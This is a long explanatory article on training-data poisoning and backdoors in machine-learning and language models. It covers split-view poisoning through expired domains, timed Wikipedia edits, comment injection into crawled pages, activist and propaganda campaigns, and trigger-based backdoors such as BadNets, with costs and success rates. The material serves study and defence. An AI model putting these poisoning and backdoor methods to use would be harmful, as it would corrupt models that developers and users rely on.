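# Training-data poisoning of deep-learning models: web-scraped data, backdoors and the limits of certification

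## What training-data poisoning is, and what the claim about deep learning says

Training-data poisoning is an attack in which someone places chosen examples in a machine-learning model's training data to make the model misbehave as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models followed. A stronger claim is that deep-learning models, the large neural networks behind image recognition and chatbots, are especially exposed to poisoning.

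Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A program repeatedly runs examples through the model, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An ordinary loss does not depend on who supplied an example or why, so a planted example affects the parameters in the same way as any other.

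Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn mainly by predicting the next one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, mostly uses text or images collected from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

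### Capability, knowledge and goal

A description of a poisoning attack must specify what the attacker can change, what he knows and what he wants. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort the field along these lines.

The attacker adds training examples or alters existing ones. These poisoned examples can be documents, labeled images or rated answers. In some attacks he also picks the labels. In others a human annotator or an antivirus program assigns them, so he needs clean-label poison, which means examples whose content and label look correct to a human reader. In some studies the attacker can insert any example, while in others he can only make small changes to existing ones.

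Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary widely. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives a worst case for testing a defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may train a substitute model on similar data and design the poison against that. According to Cinà and colleagues, such poison often works against the target system too.

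An attacker may want general damage, meaning more errors on all inputs, or one chosen error, such as the misclassification of a particular photograph. Targeted poisoning aims at a chosen error or claim, with or without a trigger, which is a particular feature in the input. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. In the first backdoor poisoning attack, published in 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

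The experiments measure poisoning by the absolute number of poisoned examples and by the poisoning rate, which is their share of the whole training set, counted in examples or tokens. The two are easy to confuse, but the same number of poisoned examples gives a lower rate in a larger training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put the same 250 poisoned documents into training sets of different sizes. The documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

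The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the planted behaviour appears. The criterion for deciding that it has appeared varies between studies, and sometimes within one. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make a model switch from English to German, and measured the share of texts generated after the trigger in which the language changed. Because a useful backdoor has to stay hidden, they also measured how often the model kept to English when the trigger was absent or a similar-looking phrase replaced it. For a second backdoor, meant to produce gibberish, they measured the rise in perplexity (roughly, how improbable each successive token is) instead of reporting a share, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

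### What counts and what does not

Training-data poisoning requires an attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes flaws that arise without one. If a gardener mistakenly puts the wrong planting date on a web page, a model may learn the error, but this is not poisoning. The distinction matters when estimating harm because an attacker, unlike someone making an honest mistake, can pick the examples that do the most damage. It matters much less for some defences, because a proof that a prediction will not change under any ten changes to the training data holds whether those changes are accidental or malicious.

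Propaganda for human readers is harder to classify because the definition used here depends on intent. An article written to sway voters may enter a pretraining set and bias the model, but it is poisoning only if its author published it so that models would learn from it. The text can be identical in both cases, so an observer who has only the text may be unable to tell which it is, and a developer worried about the effect on the model has reason to filter out both.

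The incidents that Cinà and colleagues list as real poisoning are on the other side of this distinction because people acted on a machine. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversation. Users' messages taught it offensive statements, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. In another case, extremists submitted images with false and antisemitic labels to corrupt Google's image search.

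Prompt injection is an attack in which a model reads a malicious instruction at run time. Suppose an assistant opens a web page to answer a question, and the page contains text telling it to do something else. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It is not poisoning, because the model's parameters don't change and the model behaves as before when the page is not in its input. The same page could serve as poison, though, if a developer collected it for a training set.

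An adversarial example is not poisoning either. The attacker alters the input to an unaltered model, for instance by marking a stop sign so that a classifier mistakes it for a speed limit sign. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by contrast, assumes that a poisoning attacker does not alter the test data. Backdoor attacks involve both kinds of change, because someone has to put the trigger into an input after training. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature on predictive models that need control of both training and test data. They still count as poisoning, because the trigger would do nothing without the examples planted in the training data.

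Sources differ on what to call tampering with a model's finished weights (its learned parameters). Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning. Cinà and colleagues use "data poisoning" more broadly, for any attack in which someone gains some control over the learning process, including an attack by a contractor who trains the model for a customer. The narrower usage is better for judging exposure, because an attacker who can edit the weights does not need access to the data. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can persist through fine-tuning and safety training, but they report this under model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model that others build on. This finding does not establish whether a backdoor planted through a few web pages lasts as long.

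### One poisoned image and a simple learner

Poisoning also works on simple learners, which are models, such as decision trees or linear classifiers, that take little compute to train and are easy to analyse. Researchers were poisoning such models years before deep learning became the usual target. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked a statistical spam filter with spam full of words from legitimate mail, which led the filter to block genuine messages.

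The best-known early attack is on the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The examples nearest that boundary, or on the wrong side of it, fix where it runs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied how much harm one added example could do. They set up one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the victim's: train the classifier on the clean data plus the poisoned example x. The outer problem is the attacker's: choose x so that the resulting classifier does as badly as possible on a separate sample of clean examples. The measure of "badly" is the total hinge loss,

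L(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ fₓ(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is a clean example, yᵢ is its true class, written as +1 or −1, and fₓ is the classifier that training yields once x is in the data. A clean example adds nothing to the sum if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare. Its contribution grows as the boundary moves the wrong way.

The solution of a support vector machine changes smoothly as one training point moves, as long as each example keeps its role in fixing the boundary. Biggio and colleagues could therefore calculate the direction in which L rises and move x that way in small steps, since trying every possible x would be impractical. L has many peaks, so the method finds a good one but can't guarantee that it is the highest.

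They tried it on handwritten digits, training classifiers to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each classifier had 100 training images. In the runs they present, a single poisoned image, about 1% of the training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from a random image with its label flipped, which did significantly less harm than the optimised image. The optimised images looked like hybrids of the two digits. For example, the foot of a 7 had straightened towards a 1.

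Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the result has limits. The attacker knows the whole training set, which they call generally unrealistic, though he could gather similar data as a substitute. He also chooses the label, which a spammer cannot do if recipients label their own mail. The training set was also very small, at a hundred images. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned images and averaged over repeated runs, the error rose steadily with the poisoning rate but varied a good deal from run to run.

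Poisoning can plant a backdoor in a simple learner as well as cause general damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Severi and colleagues, who planted clean-label backdoors in several kinds of malware classifier, including neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, which take a vote among decision trees.

### The argument behind "especially"

Since simple learners can fall to one image in a hundred, the claim about deep learning has to be comparative, and it needs an argument. The argument has five premises:

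1. Outsiders can write into the training data.
2. A few poisoned examples are enough.
3. The planted behaviour survives later training.
4. Inspection of the data or the finished model misses it.
5. No certificate covers models of this size.

Attackers have a working method because they can get access to the training data, they need only a small number of poisoned examples, and the effects persist. Developers cannot show that nobody has used this method, because inspection fails to detect poisoning and no certificate rules it out. Any of these five premises could be false while the others hold, and each supports the word "especially" in the claim about deep learning only to the extent that simple learners do better on the same point.

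The argument for the premise that attackers can access training data is that developers of large models scrape it from many public sources and, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, usually no single body controls all of it. Yet they also write that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world. The incidents they list (Tay, mass mailings against Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the VirusTotal scanning service) all involved systems that kept learning from what users submitted. The premise would be false if developers trained only on data whose origin and content they had verified, or if their filters reliably removed inserted pages. Of the claim's premises, this one depends least on network architecture. A linear classifier trained on the same scraped pages would be exposed to the same poisoned data, but the need for trillions of tokens pushes developers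 of deep models towards sources they cannot check.

"A few" can mean a low poisoning rate or a small absolute number, and the absolute number is the one that matters to an outsider with a limited budget. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. If the required number were shown to grow in proportion to the clean data, the premise would fail, because the largest models would be the hardest to poison. If small numbers were found to work only for crude behaviour, such as producing gibberish, the premise would apply more narrowly. The 2012 experiment isn't directly comparable because its attacker wanted to cause errors everywhere, not to teach a model one response to one trigger.

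Persistence is a matter of degree. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean data, the attack success rate of their language-switching backdoor declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Refuting the premise would require showing that ordinary post-training lowers the attack success rate to that of a model that was never poisoned, for many kinds of planted behaviour and when the developer does not know the trigger.

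Inspection works tolerably well against general damage because routine tests reveal a drop in accuracy, but they don't reveal a backdoor unless they include the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also report a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data. A detector would overturn this premise if it worked on a full pretraining set or a finished large network, raised few false alarms and needed no advance knowledge of the trigger. It would also have to withstand attackers who know how it works, because defences that stop only the attacks their designers had in mind have a poor record.

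A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every change to the training data within a stated limit. The certified radius is the number of added or removed examples the proof covers. Such proofs exist for some simple learners and for ensembles, in which several separately trained models vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes certification against training-time changes in general as relatively under-explored compared with proofs about altered inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues name very large models as an open challenge. One published certificate with a useful radius for a model of that size would refute the premise that none exists. Even if the premise is true, the absence of a proof does not show that any attack succeeds. A large model without a certificate might resist every poisoned document on the web, but its developer would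 have only experiments as evidence.

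## How poisoned pages get into web-scraped training sets

Anyone can publish a web page, but its text enters a language model's training data only if a crawler fetches the page and a series of filters keeps the text. How easily outsiders can add text to the training data depends on who controls these steps and what the filters check.

### From web page to training set

Most large language models are trained partly on Common Crawl, a web archive built by a non-profit of the same name. The non-profit collects pages with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. It does not include pages that require a login, so much of social media is missing.

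Site owners control what their pages contain, and they can block crawlers or ask them to stay away. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2025 more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers.

After the crawl, whoever builds the training set controls what goes into it. The builder may be the model's developer or a group that publishes a filtered collection for others, such as FineWeb, which draws on Common Crawl. An extraction program takes the main text out of each page's code and discards menus and other boilerplate. Another program identifies the language, so that the builder of a mostly English training set can leave out pages in other languages. Rules then reject documents that look poor, such as those that are very short or repeat themselves, and some builders add a classifier that scores quality.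 Deduplication removes near-copies. The order of these steps varies between builders.

None of these steps tests whether a text is true. Zhang and colleagues checked this with Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code for AI crawlers. Three annotators found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code documents they sampled. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the public filters used for the code model StarCoder2, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source files. Those filters normally process files from code repositories, so the faulty code could enter a training set by that route only if someone uploaded it to a repository. For pages from another kind of anti-crawler tool, a trivial formatting change raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

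An outsider doesn't control the crawl or the filters, and usually can't predict which pages will pass both. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can predict this for some datasets. They studied how an attacker would get poisoned data into a training set. Most earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker could change the training data, and studied the resulting damage.

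### Lists of addresses whose content can change

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage the maintainers from distributing copies. An attacker can replace an image after the maintainers list it but before someone downloads it, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. They focused on domain names, which owners lease and sometimes let lapse. Whoever leases a lapsed name next controls what every listed address under it returns.

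In August 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were hosted on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of the dataset. Older lists had a larger share of images on expired domains. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, the share was 6.48%, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.32% of the dataset. Domains can also expire before a list is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of about 0.1% of it. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

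Such an attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. They recorded over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

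The new owner of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which stay fixed in the list. To test whether this stops the attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on the result. For each of ten pictures, they chose a wrong class and substituted the picture for the images paired with 1,000 existing captions that mentioned that class. The trained model put six of the ten pictures in the chosen class, an attack success rate of 60%. In a parallel test with ten other harmless pictures, a safety filter that relies on such a model flagged nine as unsafe. Each target required 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. However, all twenty targets shared one training run, so the overall poisoning rate was up to about 0.005%, and a single run cannot show how much the results would vary.

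The opportunity had existed for years, so the researchers also checked whether anyone had used it by looking for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. The image dataset Conceptual Captions 3M contained one match, a domain reseller that returned advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but could inspect only a few thousand of its more than four million domains with altered images.

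### Snapshots at predictable times

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to be on the page at that moment.

Copying Wikipedia for a snapshot took nearly a day, and the program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues used records of earlier copies to predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. They made no edits themselves, but compared their predictions with 18 months of Wikipedia's editing history, in which about a third of reversions took more than an hour. A planted edit fails if it arrives after the article is copied or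 if an editor removes it before then. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these two risks could have got poisoned text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot.

The paper acknowledges that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would in practice stop anyone long before that. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could try again. Smaller editions were often more exposed because their copying times are more regular. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues analysed, and reached 25.3% in the worst case.

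### Content hashes and slower snapshots

The defence against split-view poisoning is to publish a content hash of each image along with its address. A content hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The download program recomputes the hash and discards every image that does not match. When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets came with hashes, and most download programs for those two ignored them. By 2024, six more datasets offered hashes, including LAION-400M, and the most widely used download program had an option to check them.

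Checking hashes did not become the default. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and LAION made its hashes optional. The reason is that many images no longer match their hashes after a site harmlessly resizes or recompresses them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals, so a developer who required matching hashes would have lost two thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a different image with the same hash.

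A hash also shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, so an image that was already poisoned will pass the check. The method depends on an honest maintainer and a clean original, and an archive of the changing web has no trusted original. For Common Crawl, Carlini and colleagues could suggest little beyond accepting content only when it appears on many independent sites.

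To protect Wikipedia, the paper proposes copying the articles in random order over a longer period. If the copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90% of articles would be safe from a malicious edit made at an arbitrary moment, provided that the attacker did not keep restoring it. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps much with rarely visited articles or with false statements that look correct to an editor. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

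The peer reviewers who accepted the paper objected that the attacks reveal no new flaw, because they work only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues answered that the checks were missing almost everywhere, which is what matters for the claim about exposure.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. Most of the rest comes from millions of ordinary sites, and nobody can buy or time them all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a cruder approach, in which automated accounts leave comments on a very large number of pages in the hope that some end up in a training set. They estimated the chance that a single attempt succeeds as a product of three probabilities:

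P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

P(injectable) is the chance that a page has a comment section. P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page remains after text extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the filters then keep the page.

To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release. For the other two, they simulated the attack, because posting on live sites could have harmed the owners and readers. They replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through a standard extraction program and the filters behind Dolma 3. On their own test sites, they confirmed that posted comments appear in the saved pages and the extracted text.

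| Step | Who controls it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Site owner | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | Common Crawl or the developer | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | Developer | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | Developer | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | Developer | 47.1% |

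Each share refers to what the previous step let through. The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages, and deduplication made no difference. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134,

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' experiments into the training set, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.00134, or 186,000 attempts. Since most of these would meet a page without comments, he would actually place only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this well within reach of automated commenting.

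The 3.4% figure is generous because it includes pages where visitors need an account to comment. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, at most 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without one. If the attacker can use only those pages, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to roughly 820,000. He could also register accounts, so the true number may lie between this and the earlier estimate. The sample is also biased in the attacker's favour because it consists of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after he posts.

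Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. To reach that share, an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl, which would take billions of attempts. The number of attempts needed to poison 250 documents is a more useful measure of the threat.

The filters did not specifically target the planted text. Pages with planted comments passed at a rate of 5.5% and pages with their natural comments at 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The pass rate also did not improve significantly when they had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters. Both results make sense if whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it.

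Developers sometimes also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes artificial triggers much more reliably than fluent falsehoods. In tests on about 300 documents for each type of poison, a claim that one company was better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, a backdoor's trigger in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%.

Graf and colleagues found that buying online advertisements, which anyone can do, does not work as a way to put text on other people's pages. More than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages contained no text advertisements, because the archive saves a page before the scripts that load the advertisements have run. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in full, most of the advertisements sat in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. The little text that did appear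 came from Google or from stray code, never from an advertiser.

Graf and colleagues admit several limits to their estimate for comments. It relies on a single open set of filters, and other developers' filters may keep more or less. It also uses Common Crawl in place of large AI companies' private crawlers, which may visit other pages. Sites may also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved page. The study does show that comments can reach the training set through at least one realistic pipeline, and when Graf and colleagues trained small models on text of this kind, the models' preferences shifted. The most direct remedy they suggest is for developers to remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast anyone can post.

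### Campaigns to contaminate training data

Protest groups and propaganda networks have already tried to influence AI models in this way. The evidence that a model has changed as a result is much weaker than the evidence that a campaign intends to poison models or that its text is in a training set.

Site owners who support Poison Fountain pass its output to AI crawlers that visit their sites. The project's stated aim, according to its website, is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," Futurism reported in January 2026. An anonymous member told a reporter that the people behind it work for major US AI companies.

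Some of this material has reached the archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that serve such output. The addresses included crawler tarpits, which are meant mainly to waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. In FineWeb, which is closer to what a model learns from, they report a single page, from a tarpit. The 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 used by Souly and colleagues, which all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. These contain assorted errors and nonsense that would not teach a model any one behavior. Zhang and colleagues do not report any effect on a trained model.

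The movement to poison training data is smaller than its publicity suggests. Zhang and colleagues identified actions against AI across the Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over it, and only 4.6% of those actions involved data poisoning. The developer of Poison Fountain wrote more than half of the posts in its forum.

Reports of quick success tend to involve live search rather than training. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to state that Donald Trump had died. AdNews describes the language model as having absorbed the claim, but because the false report was about a recent event, the summary more likely repeated a page retrieved when the user asked. The Schneier on Security blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented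 a competition on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating the story less than 24 hours later. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, because developers do not train and release a new model in a day.

The Pravda network is a much larger operation. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, recounts that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024 as a group of over 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to flood training data more than to reach human readers. Investigators inferred this aim from the network's behaviour, so the evidence of intent is weaker than for Poison Fountain. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated false stories from the network in about a third of their responses. This figure alone does not show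 whether the chatbots learned the stories in training or retrieved them from the web.

The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. But a list of domains cannot catch all propaganda. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda domains missed most of the documents that supported these narratives, because the narratives also appeared on mainstream sites.

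The clearest evidence that state-backed text can change a model comes from a case with no known intent to poison training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which identifies state media in pretraining data, cites a study from the same year on media coordinated by the Chinese state. The study's researchers found such text in multilingual training sets. When they continued a model's pretraining on it, the model became more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the text and the amount themselves, so the experiment shows that such text can affect a model but does not measure its effect on any released model.

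None of these studies and news reports documents a production model backdoored through web data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that companies' filtering makes commercial systems considerably harder to poison. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot measure how well those private filters work. The public filters that Zhang and colleagues tested let faulty code through almost as often as sound code. The lack of a known case is also weak evidence of safety, since a backdoor is hard to notice without its trigger.

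## How a few examples teach a network a hidden rule

Once poisoned examples are in the training set, ordinary training creates the backdoor. The training program adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, a method called gradient descent. It computes each step from the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased.

Suppose a hundred training images of various animals carry the same small mark and the label "cat". Some show dogs, so a few training steps will link floppy ears with "cat", but the many clean images of dogs soon reverse those steps. Clean images almost never contain the mark, so nothing reverses the steps that link the mark with "cat", and those steps add up. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) expresses this by approximating the sum of the gradients from N poisoned examples as N times a single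 gradient that comes from the trigger, which here is the mark.

A backdoor barely changes accuracy on a developer's test images because they don't contain the mark that triggers it, and the parameters that respond to the mark contribute almost nothing when it is absent. Accuracy falls only if the model has to learn the hidden rule with parameters it also needs for clean images.

Models often learn the planted rule early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked nine attacks on image classifiers and found that in the first few epochs (passes through the training set) the average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Stronger attacks made it fall faster. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most cases, but with the simple patch attack of 2017 the loss fell more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones. The backdoor still worked, so a backdoor does not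 have to be easier to learn than the real task. The earlier study had also tested that attack, so the speed of learning seems to depend on the training set-up as well as the trigger.

### The first demonstrations

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the simple patch attack in *BadNets* (2017). They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks the result on private test images. The customer chooses the architecture, so a dishonest trainer cannot attach a separate trigger detector. The trainer has to find weights that make the ordinary network both classify images and detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training set.

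Researchers began with a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some training images, added a single bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner that was otherwise always dark, and changed the copies' labels. In 90 experiments with the single pixel, they tried every way of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. In a harder version, the trigger had to turn every digit into the next one up, which worked on more than 99% of images.

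The second test used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, and the trigger was a sticker on the sign. Three poisoned networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. One of them also classified a photograph of a real stop sign as a speed limit sign, with 95% confidence, after the researchers put a sticky note on the sign. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without poisoning and 87.1% to 90.2% with it. In the worst of the three networks, however, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a developer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

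Gu and colleagues also looked for the planted rule inside the networks. In the digit network, some of the filters in the first layer, which respond to small patterns of pixels, had become dedicated to detecting the trigger. The traffic sign network had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that were active only when a sticker was present, which suggests that the network had learned to detect stickers over several layers.

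These attacks required far more access than a stranger on the web has. The attacker controlled the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked. They report success after poisoning 10% of the training images, which for the digits means thousands of images.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, reduced both the access an attacker needs and the number of poisoned examples. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few labeled images. They attacked a face recognition network trained from scratch on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they took a photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, and labeled them as someone else. They then tested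 the trained network on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. The attack succeeded on every image in all ten repetitions. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned network.

Five poisoned images in 600,000 is a rate of less than 0.001%, but that figure makes the attack look more impressive than it was. To balance the classes, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person in every epoch, so the poisoned images' share of training depended mainly on how many genuine images had the same label. The average person had roughly 470 images, and five is about 1% of that. The planted rule was also narrow, covering only near-copies of one photograph.

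A rule that works for anyone who wears a certain accessory needs more examples. When Chen and colleagues added a picture of sunglasses to 57 training faces, the network gave the attacker's label, with at least 85% confidence, to about 90% of test faces with the same glasses. Other glasses never set off the backdoor. The choice of trigger mattered a great deal. When they made the glasses faint in the training images, 57 examples were still enough for the sunglasses, but a large pair with thin black frames succeeded only 7.25% of the time.

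The response to a trigger also increased with the trigger's strength. In another experiment, 115 training images had a faint random pattern blended into them. At test time, the attack success rate was 1.83% with the pattern at half its training strength, 53.74% at the same strength and 97.43% at two and a half times that strength. This is expected if the network adds the trigger's contribution to the other evidence in the image and changes the label when the sum crosses a threshold.

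### A worked illustration

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a threshold can depend on the number of poisoned examples in one kind of training and on their share in another. A logistic classifier adds up the evidence in an input to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability for the attacker's class, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the clean evidence scores −3 against that class, which gives a probability of 4.7%. One further weight, w, starts at zero and affects only inputs with the trigger. Such an input scores

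s = −3 + w,

and the answer flips when w passes 3.

Each poisoned example raises w by 0.05 times the classifier's error on that example, which is 1 − p. The first one raises it by 0.048. As w grows the error shrinks, so that near the tipping point each example adds only about 0.025. Treating the steps as continuous gives the number needed:

n ≈ (3 + 1 − e^(−3)) / 0.05 ≈ 79.

About 79 poisoned examples flip the answer in a single pass through the data. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so don't change w.

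The result changes if the developer trains the same classifier to convergence, which means going through the data until the weights settle, and adds a penalty on large weights. Let the loss be the average over all training examples plus half of 0.0001 times w². Training stops moving w when the push from the poisoned examples equals the pull of the penalty:

q (1 − p) = 0.0001 w,

where q is the poisoning rate in examples. At the tipping point w is 3 and p is one half, so q must be 0.0006, or 0.06%.

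| Training examples | Poison needed in a single pass | Poison needed at convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79 | 6 |
| 10 million | 79 | 6,000 |

Training to convergence makes the attack easier in the smaller set, because training repeats the same six examples. It makes the attack harder in the larger set, because averaging over more clean data weakens the effect of each poisoned example while the penalty stays the same. Without a penalty, one poisoned example would eventually be enough in either set. If the developer added a fixed penalty to the total loss instead of the average loss, the attack would again need a fixed number of poisoned examples.

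Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more in language models than their share of the training data, which resembles the single-pass case. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the hidden rule.

The calculation makes two large simplifications. It holds the clean score fixed at −3, but more clean training could make the classifier more confident. At a score of −10, a single pass would require about 220 poisoned examples instead of 79. The calculation also gives the trigger its own weight. In a real network, the trigger shares parameters with other features, so clean examples can weaken the planted rule even though they don't contain the trigger.

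The classifier in this example can learn a backdoor even though it has no hidden layers, because the ordinary task leaves one of its weights unused. That unused weight gives it room to learn an extra rule.

### Excess capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) formalize this idea of room as memorization capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider a two-class task and a learner that picks, from a family of classifiers, one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. They assume that one classifier in the family solves the ordinary task perfectly. Some inputs, such as images with a trigger, do not occur in ordinary data. The memorization capacity is the largest number of separate groups of these inputs to which the learner could attach any combination of labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

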